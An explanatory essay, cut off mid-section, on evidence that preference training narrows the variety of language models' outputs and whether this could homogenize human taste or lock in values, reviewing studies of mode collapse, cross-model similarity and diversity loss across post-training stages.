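# Homogenization of taste under large-scale preference optimization as a case of value lock-in

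## What is being claimed when people say AI is flattening taste and locking in values?

Companies that make chatbots and image generators tune them on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Critics argue that this tuning makes the systems produce a narrower range of styles and ideas than they could, that users drift towards the same range, and that the narrowed taste could become nearly permanent. Homogenization means that works from different models or different people become more alike as a group. The worry about permanence draws on the idea of value lock-in, which comes from writing about the long-term future.

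When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*). Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes the worry look somewhat stronger than most of the others would. If a few hundred people asked their chatbots for such a metaphor, most would get a river. Each would have a decent answer, and any problem would lie in how similar the answers are to one another, which no single user would see.

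### How a chatbot gets its style

A language model starts as a base model, which a developer trains only to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and it writes by repeatedly picking a fragment at random according to those probabilities. A base model can continue a text in the same form, such as a recipe or a quarrel, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

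Everything after that is post-training, which normally begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. According to Lambert in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for one specialized domain, and about a million prompts can be enough for an excellent general model. People wrote the answers in many early datasets, but other language models now write most of them, which is one way models from different companies might come to sound alike.

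Imitation requires someone who can supply a good answer. For much of what people ask of a chatbot, judging an answer is easier than writing one, and there may be no correct answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is right or wrong, but most readers could say which they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks one. The rater may be a paid contractor, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI has shown two replies side by side, or someone choosing among several pictures from an image generator.

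Raters cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the raters' choices. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

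where e is about 2.718. Say the river metaphor scores 2 and a metaphor about a pickpocket scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the river. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training runs the formula in reverse: it starts from the choices that raters made and adjusts the reward model until those choices come out as probable as possible.

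Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". The 73% could mean that every rater picks the river about three times in four, or that about three-quarters of raters always pick it and the rest never do. The formula gives the same score gap in both cases. A single score also reflects tone, format, length, honesty and taste, as well as the rater's culture and any influence from the interface.

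Next, in preference optimization, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from comparisons to optimization, is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

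A model trained only to maximize the score can end up producing text that is far from ordinary writing. Developers have therefore usually subtracted a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model as it stood when preference optimization began. This is called the KL penalty because it uses Kullback and Leibler's measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, it lowers the score when the model makes some answers much more probable than the reference model did. A large value of β, the strength of the penalty, keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small value lets it concentrate its probability on the few answers that score highest.

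*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on the method, says the KL penalty is partly meant to deter the model from "collapsing to a single mode" (a mode is a peak in the distribution, in effect one favourite answer). So some of the people who developed the method expected narrowing and used the penalty partly to limit it. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 training recipes for two Chinese model families, GLM and Kimi, drop it. Those recipes are for agents that use tools, where a program can often check the result, so they are weak evidence about how companies now train for prose style.

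*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, gives a plausible reason why a company would put up with less varied output. Tuning often makes the default output much better, which a casual user notices at once, but the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

### Where the term "mode collapse" came from

Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's outputs on a few answers when many good ones exist. Researchers first used the term for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that tended to produce only a few types of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous researcher who did the work at the AI company Conjecture, did much to popularize the term in discussions of language models.

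Janus repeatedly asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" and kept getting the reply that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave more than 99% probability to each successive fragment of the reply. An earlier base model, davinci, gave many different replies. The two models differed just as clearly when prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97.

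Adding randomness did not bring the variety back. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next fragment of text, and a setting of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Raising it to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. Janus also rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue. The model often still ended by saying that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real, in one case in exactly the same words.

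The post recounts Paul Christiano's anecdote about an accident at OpenAI. Staff had optimized a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party.

The post originally attributed text-davinci-002's behaviour to RLHF, but janus soon had to withdraw that claim because OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. A comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cites OpenAI's later description, which says that text-davinci-002 was trained with a supervised method called FeedME and that RLHF was introduced with text-davinci-003. The following year, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models.

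The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause, but it does not rule out human preferences. FeedME fine-tuned the model on samples that had received high ratings, so human judgements still selected the text. Janus observed a real effect but attributed it to the wrong cause, or at best to half of the right one.

### Four kinds of diversity

Diversity is a property of a set, and people who say that AI reduces it have different sets in mind.

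Diversity can be measured across the answers one model gives to the same request, or across the answers different models give. Mode collapse is a loss of diversity within one model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of diversity separately in *Artificial Hivemind*, the paper that made the river example well known. Either kind can exist without the other. If every chatbot had one fixed metaphor for time but each had a different one, no chatbot would show any variety, but the market as a whole would show plenty. If every chatbot instead drew evenly on the same six metaphors, each would look varied, but a user would gain nothing by switching between them.

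Diversity between people is the spread of what users themselves write, like and believe. It can fall even when every user benefits. A student who replaces a flat opening line with a model's line about a river has probably improved the essay, but if two hundred students do the same, the essays as a set are duller. Diversity between people can also stay the same however narrow the models are, since people can read the line about the river and write something else.

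Measuring diversity over time means comparing any of these sets with the same set at an earlier date. Lock-in is a claim about change over time, so a single snapshot cannot establish it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for changes over time in the messages people send to GPT models. They found sustained drops in diversity after the release of new versions, along with some increases.

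In every case, the result depends on which differences are counted. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) points out that a set of outputs can have a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning, as fifty differently worded sentences about a river might. Both wording and meaning matter for claims about taste, because people can have a taste for a turn of phrase as well as for an idea. Studies of semantic diversity, or difference in meaning, usually turn each text into a long list of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are.

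### What lock-in would mean

Value lock-in here means a state in which one set of values is dominant and very hard to displace for a very long time. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry defines the term more strictly, as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" more loosely, for any ideas, values or beliefs that reach "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives fade.

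Dominance is the easy half. A fashion in prose or furniture can be dominant for ten years and then go, and nobody would call that lock-in. Among the events that could have extremely persistent effects, 

 Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists the creation of institutions that artificial general intelligence would enforce, which is much heavier machinery than a chatbot's prose style.

Taste is also not quite the same as values. Nobody's moral outlook depends on rivers. The reply about bugs is a better candidate for a value, since "it is up to the individual to decide" is both a verbal tic and a stance on who gets to settle a question of fact. If many people read that phrase every day, some might adopt the stance along with the wording.

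### The claim as a chain

Taken whole, the claim has five links:

1. The outputs of AI systems narrow.
2. Preference training causes the narrowing.
3. The style that survives reflects the preferences of particular people.
4. Users move towards that style in their own writing and taste.
5. The result persists and resists correction.

Writers often treat evidence for one link in the argument as evidence for the others. Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs of models are, but they present the result as a reason to worry about the long-term homogenization of human thought. Rios-Sialer argues that homogenization should be central to AI safety because many small narrowings add up to a loss of human influence over culture. Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would connect the models to people, in which models learn beliefs from users, reinforce them, and then learn the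 reinforced beliefs back.

Each link in the argument can fail independently. Outputs may be less narrow than they look, because two answers to the same question resemble each other whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection to *Artificial Hivemind*. The narrowing may also be real but mostly not caused by preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found strong convergence immediately after supervised fine-tuning, and could elicit it from base models by prompting alone. The surviving style may reflect nobody's preferences, since it is hard to imagine any rater asking for the number 97, for example. Users may dislike the style and avoid it, and the common use of terms like "ChatGPTese" and "AI slop" suggests that some do. Even a taste that users have adopted may fade when companies release models that write differently.

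Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give all five together about 33%. But some links matter more to the argument than others. If preference training is not the cause, users can still drift towards the models' shared style, but adjusting the last stage of training would do little to fix a pattern that the base model already had. If the style reflects nobody in particular, then no group is imposing its taste on the rest, though the complaint about sameness still holds. If users' taste does not shift, the narrowing is a product defect and cannot lead to lock-in by this route.

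## How alike are the answers of different language models?

Most discussion of this question starts from *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 user requests to a chatbot, each with many good answers. One asks for a short blurb introducing a religion called The Next Exodus Society, and another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. They took 100 of the requests and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times.

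They then scored how similar the answers were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When the answers came from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. So switching to another model changed the answers only a little more than asking the same model again. In one case, two models returned identical text.

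People often quote the figures for different models as "71–82% similar", but this doesn't mean that about three-quarters of the answers matched. Much of the later dispute is about what the figures mean.

### How to score the similarity of two texts

An embedding model produces the list of numbers that stands for each text. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose lists have 1,536 numbers. Training pushes an embedding model to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

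similarity(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the arrows. With only two numbers per text, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and give 0. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average over those pairs is the figure for one model and one request.

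The score reflects everything the embedding model picks up, including topic, language, length and tone as well as the idea. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different metaphors, but they will get a fairly high score because both are short English sentences that compare time to something. To tell whether 0.8 is high, we need to know what two answers would score if they had only the request in common.

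### What to compare 0.8 with

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to different requests, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 is much higher, but a pair of answers to different requests might consist of the blurb about the religion and the answer about oxygen. Two answers to the same request would score higher than that as long as both stayed on topic, whether people or models wrote them.

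Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter standard in their September 2026 reanalysis. They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answer the same request but express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used two methods to decide which answers expressed different ideas. In the first, a clustering algorithm grouped answers by their embeddings. In the second, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the answers and assigned each to one core idea without seeing any embeddings.

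The typical pair with different ideas scored 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. The original paper treats scores above 0.8 as convergence, and 32% of these pairs were above that level by the first method and 20% by the second. Of all the original same-request pairs, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to add variety.

So an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests. The stricter comparison could be somewhat too strict, because it uses only answers that models wrote. If all the models write about time at the same length and in the same tone, that shared style also raises the scores of pairs with different ideas, and some real sameness is counted as normal. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for this across topics and found almost no effect. Answers to different requests scored 0.111 when they came from the same model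 and 0.109 when they came from different models. Without answers from people, they could not rule out an effect within a topic.

The similarity score is also imprecise. Given one pair of answers that share an idea and one pair that do not, it scores the pair with the shared idea higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A finding that models "converge above 0.8" is therefore fairly weak evidence that their answers share an idea.

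### One river and many rarer images

The original paper's main illustration plotted the time metaphors, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Such a plot reduces the 1,536 numbers representing each answer to two. For the answers from the 43 models, the best two dimensions captured only about 18% of the variation, so groups that appear distinct in a plot may not exist in the full data.

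Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a language model read each answer and note what it compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 original answers. A thief came next with 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. One image dominated and the others were rare, with no second cluster. About four in five answers from the 15 newer models they tested also used the river.

This correction is evidence against the two-cluster description, but the models' answers still do not look varied. Most of the rare images came from a few models that reply with several metaphors. In the newer set, 26 of the 37 images appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Of the 617 answers that offered just one, 85% used a river and 5% used a pickpocket, the next most common image.

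Other topics were often much less concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues also sampled 100 answers on each of twelve topics and labeled each answer with a single idea. The most common idea accounted for 72% of the metaphors about change, 68% about time and 63% about the Internet. For love and travel it was a little over 40%, and for hope, food, beauty and nature it was under a quarter.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on October 6, 2026, and conceded several of these points. The first version said that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters", while the revision describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The revision also says that pairs of answers to different requests are "not a matched baseline". The first version called for solutions "at the model training level", but the revision presents training as only one part of the solution, which leaves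 room for easier measures such as changing the prompt. Jiang and colleagues softened their main claim less. The abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect and "strikingly similar" outputs from different models, and the discussion of the plot still includes a secondary cluster about a weaver.

### The missing human answers

Nobody has measured whether ten people asked for a metaphor about time would give ten different ones, as the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested they might when it announced the award. The people in Jiang and colleagues' study rated the models' answers, and often disagreed about which were better, but they did not write their own.

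The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. If four in five people would also write about a river, the models are reproducing human habits and have not collapsed. People do sometimes converge. Most English speakers, for example, would complete "as busy as a" with "bee". The worry about flattened taste applies only if models' writing is less varied than that of the people whose writing they might replace, and a similarity score for models alone cannot establish that.

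Collecting human answers is now hard. Schaeffer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer three of the prompts in a small pilot, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A credible comparison with human answers would need a way to verify who wrote them.

It would also need to separate differences between people from differences within one person. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement between models on a scale set by human disagreement. It cites an older experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which people selected sentences from a text. Different people chose different sentences, and the same people chose differently when they repeated the task later. Fifty answers from one model are more like fifty answers from one person than single answers from fifty people, and nobody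 knows how varied one person's fifty metaphors about time would be.

For some other tasks, researchers do have human answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares human and model answers on three tasks: listing unusual uses for everyday objects, naming words that are as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, the researchers took one sample of human answers as a reference. They then measured how much of it a second human sample of the same size covered, and how much a sample of model answers covered. An answer covers the reference answers it is close to. For uses of a rope, a model's suggestion of lassoing cattle covers a person's "lasso cows and steer" but not "wear it as a belt".

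The second human sample covered about 89% of the map in every task, while the models, at the ordinary temperature setting of 1, covered between 50% and 55%. This comparison is a much better test than a similarity score alone, because people and models go through the same procedure and the human result provides a benchmark. Nearly all the models' answers fell within the human range, but too many were near its center. The gap was widest for human answers that few other people had given. In the fan fiction, models tended to miss passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books and passages in fragmentary prose.

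The models in this study were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best chatbots of 2026. The larger models did not consistently cover more than the smaller ones, but that size range is too narrow to conclude much about frontier models.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) provides the nearest comparison to the time metaphors. It compares people's metaphors for how an experience felt with metaphors from models playing the part of various people, including native and non-native speakers of English. No group of model-written metaphors was as varied as the human ones. This makes it less likely that people's metaphors for time would be as alike as the models', although time has an unusually strong traditional image and the experiences may not have one.

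### One-word answers from 105 models

Questions with one-word answers avoid the trouble with similarity scores, because a program can compare the answers exactly. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) sent 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, which produced about 78,000 usable answers. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word once plurals and spelling are standardized.

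Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, and rose 92% for flowers. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the typical category. For virtues, the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", and the next most common, "apple", made up about 5%.

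Small or obscure models do not explain the agreement, since the 87 models from major labs gave slightly more concentrated answers than the full set. Word frequency does not explain it either. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but it was 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would have averaged 12%, but it averaged 63%. When Parikh dropped the one-word requirement, oak still came first in 95% of the replies about trees. For painters, dropping it changed the favourite from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, probably because "Picasso" is the more natural one-word name.

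For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published data on the first example people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. The table also includes figures from Yang and colleagues, which measure breadth, so a higher number in their results means more variety.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer, 20 one-word categories (Parikh) | 69% | 36% |
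| Share answering "oak" for a tree (Parikh) | 95% | 31% |
| Share of human answers covered, unusual uses (Yang and colleagues) | 50% | 89% |
| Share of human answers covered, unrelated words (Yang and colleagues) | 55% | 89% |
| Share of human answers covered, fan fiction (Yang and colleagues) | 53% | 89% |

The models also rarely gave the second most common human answers. About 14% of people named an orange first when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". Countries were the clearest exception. Two-thirds of the people, who were American, named the United States. The models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others because they had no home country to give as an obvious answer.

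The human and model answers are not fully comparable, because the human data come from American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give exactly one per answer. Each model also answered eight times, so the results mix repetition by one model with agreement between models. To correct for this, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes, against 34% of people's. Undergraduates are probably less varied than people in general, so a broader sample would likely widen the gap.

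This result is the best evidence that different models choose the same thing, and it does not depend on embeddings. But its scope is narrow. Naming a tree calls for a typical example, and a shared answer such as "oak" harms nobody. The result supports claims about taste only if models make choices within a story or an essay in a similar way.

### The same few names in fiction

Character names are a useful test of how alike models' answers are, because a writer has to choose them and they can be counted automatically. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include the same five elements, given as pictures or as a list of words. Many of the stories tested ways of reducing repetition, so the figures below come only from those in which the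 models could choose names freely.

Their main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the chance is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The average was 7.3%. A model that used only about 14 names, all equally often, would score the same. The models used many more names than that, but very unevenly, and a model typically gave its most common name to more than one in five characters.

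Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' top five names was in the top five of the official birth registers the researchers used. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. Birth registers are an imperfect comparison because novelists do not name characters the way parents name children. A count of names in published short stories would have been better.

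The favourite names also differed between models, which is unexpected given the tree and tool answers. Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber in English, Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias and Qwen 3.6 35B favoured Elara. Language also made a large difference. The lists of the 50 most common names in two languages shared, on average, only about nine names. So each model uses the same names heavily, but the names only partly overlap between models. An editor reading stories from one model would soon notice the repetition, but could find some variety by switching to another.

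### How much variety a second model adds

Jiang and colleagues tried to measure this mixing directly. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, a random 50 would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models than to the figure for interchangeable ones, but it is hard to say whether it is a lot without knowing the figure for 25 human writers.

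The evidence on whether models are growing more alike is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It divided them by release date into nine successive groups and measured the distance (one minus the similarity) between answers from different companies' models in the same group. On a test that asks for unusual uses of objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models.

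These distances come from embeddings, so changes in length or layout could account for part of the fall. This is a particular concern for the unusual-uses test, because Patel and colleagues scored each model's whole list as one text. Parikh used exact matching and found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist with successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. When he separated small models from flagship ones, he found no clear trend across the major companies. The sameness seems to persist in newer models, but it is probably too early to say that it is steadily getting worse.

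Individual models differ in how closely they match the rest. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were, judged by the answers of all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conformist, with a score equivalent to always giving an answer that the other models give half the time. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 was the least conformist, with a score equivalent to giving answers that the others give about one time in 39. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were errors, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Claude Fable 5 differed more consistently, naming gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, where the usual answer was cheddar. Such a model adds variety to the market even though its own answers to that question don't vary.

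Even models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap when they pooled their models' answers. Each added model gave few human answers that the earlier models had missed, and the whole pool covered less than one human sample did, although the pool was larger.

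Parikh's conclusion that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution" is fair for short answers with an obvious favourite, but too strong for the names in stories, where the favourites differ between models. For the ordinary requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, different models' answers are more alike than the shared request alone explains, but nobody yet knows how much more alike they are than different people's answers.

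## Is preference training what removes the variety?

If preference training makes a model's answers alike, variety should drop when developers apply it. Testing this requires copies of one model saved before and after each stage of its training. Few developers release such copies, so most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than the chatbots most people use. In those models, preference training reduces variety, but supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often reduces it more.

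### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which uses a separate model to judge whether texts imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. To test whether the reward model alone explained this, Kirk and colleagues had the supervised model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Variety across posts stayed about the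 same or increased. So the raters' preferences alone did not make summaries of different posts more alike, and the optimization itself must have contributed.

A stronger KL penalty should in principle protect variety, but it made summaries of the same post less varied and also lowered summary quality.

On a second task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the supervised and RLHF models. They suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. Another reason may be that the supervised model for the first task imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while the one for the second task imitated answers written by a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A model that has imitated thousands of people has more variety to lose than one that has imitated a single model. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but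 it fits what later studies found.

The experiment also began measuring variety only after supervised fine-tuning, so it could not show how much had already been lost. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured it at every step, and reported that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity, one in the model's predictions for the next word fragment and the other in the finished texts.

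### Three lineages from one base model

The most detailed analysis is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Each has 7 billion parameters, and all descend from the same base model.

The Think lineage reasons step by step before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization followed, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The Instruct lineage answers directly. It went through the same stages, but its example answers came from a broader mix of sources, including three GPT models. The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning or preference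 optimization.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and code to stories and contested political or moral topics. They measured variety of wording, distance in meaning, and logical disagreement, and estimated how many distinct answers the 16 amounted to. The table shows how much the distance in meaning changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

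| Lineage and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Think, contested topics | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
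| Instruct, contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Think, news summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
| Instruct, news summaries | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |

On average, then, imitation removed more variety than preference optimization in both lineages. But the Instruct figures need careful interpretation, because the developers started that lineage's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model rather than the base model. Think's own supervised fine-tuning had already cut diversity to 38% of the base level. Imitating the broader mix then raised it to 62%, so the apparent 38% loss from imitation was actually a partial recovery. Preference optimization then cut diversity to 39% of the base level, removing more than a third of the variety the model had at that point.

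Karouzos and colleagues think the broader sources explain the recovery, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may itself have effects. No version of Olmo 3 shows what the broader mix would have done to the base model directly, or what preference optimization would do to a model that had not first been trained by imitation. These missing comparisons matter because whichever stage comes first has the most variety to remove.

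The 23% average for preference optimization in Instruct also comes largely from summaries, code reasoning and mathematics. Preference optimization removed 53% of the variety on news summaries, but only 9% on stories and 11% on contested topics. On the tasks closest to taste, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing in both lineages.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they stayed close to it in quality. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Nothing in their training rewarded good stories, and a judge model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time. These results show that further training doesn't automatically reduce diversity, but they don't show that a developer can skip the other two stages and still have a useful chatbot.

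Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning made the answers alike. They report that variety did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing is in the trained weights. Their figures show no recovery on most tasks, but on all three summarization tasks the final Think model's answers became roughly twice as varied without the reasoning, while their quality fell steeply.

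### Stories and contested topics

Sixteen stories written by the base model from one prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with 2.6 for both final models. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became much more varied, so a reader who looked only at vocabulary would have thought the range of stories had grown.

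Preference optimization played a small part in both the gain in quality and the loss of variety. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Instruct already won 93% of its comparisons and had lost about half the base model's variety. Preference optimization then added about four points of quality and reduced variety by nine points. The win rates probably overstate the tuned models' quality, because the judge is also a tuned chatbot and may favor the style it shares with them, and because a base model is easy to beat.

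The loss on contested topics was even larger, at 78% in both lineages. Think's answers to the same question still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected several points of view or just inconsistency. Their measures also don't show which views disappeared.

A controlled experiment shows that imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning, can entrench one view as effectively as preference optimization. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of a model to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, direct preference optimization on one of these and RLHF on another. Each method made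 the trained side the model's usual answer, even in free-form replies and on topics left out of the training. With supervised fine-tuning, this took only a small fraction of one pass through the data.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. Usually they could no longer identify which answer matched the view they were supposed to express. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training data entirely one-sided, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about commercial chatbots, whose training mixes many aims. But the result is evidence against the idea that imitation teaches a model to follow instructions without changing its outlook.

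### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a base model gives six different answers to a sum and five are wrong, training should remove those five. Complaints about sameness concern questions that have several good answers, of which the trained model gives only one.

Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance in meaning among all 16 answers, and then among only the correct ones. Any fall in this distance that also appears among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

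On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the average distance among all programs fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.318. Among working programs, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop of 0.032. About nine-tenths of the apparent collapse in variety therefore came from the disappearance of broken programs. However, the base model rarely wrote a working program, so its figure for working programs depends on the few problems it solved more than once.

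Other tasks gave very different results. Real narrowing made up 38% of the loss on a second programming set, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format. The answers to those instructions are ordinary prose, so they are closer to the writing that critics worry about than answers to the other five tasks.

Stories can't be marked correct or incorrect, so this method cannot show how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 was a loss of good stories. Incoherent stories can differ as much as good ones do, and the base model probably wrote a fair number of incoherent ones. Shypula and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models when only high-quality outputs are counted. The loss of variety among good stories is probably smaller than the full fall, but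 the result for constrained prose makes it unlikely to be close to zero.

### Favourites that the base model already had

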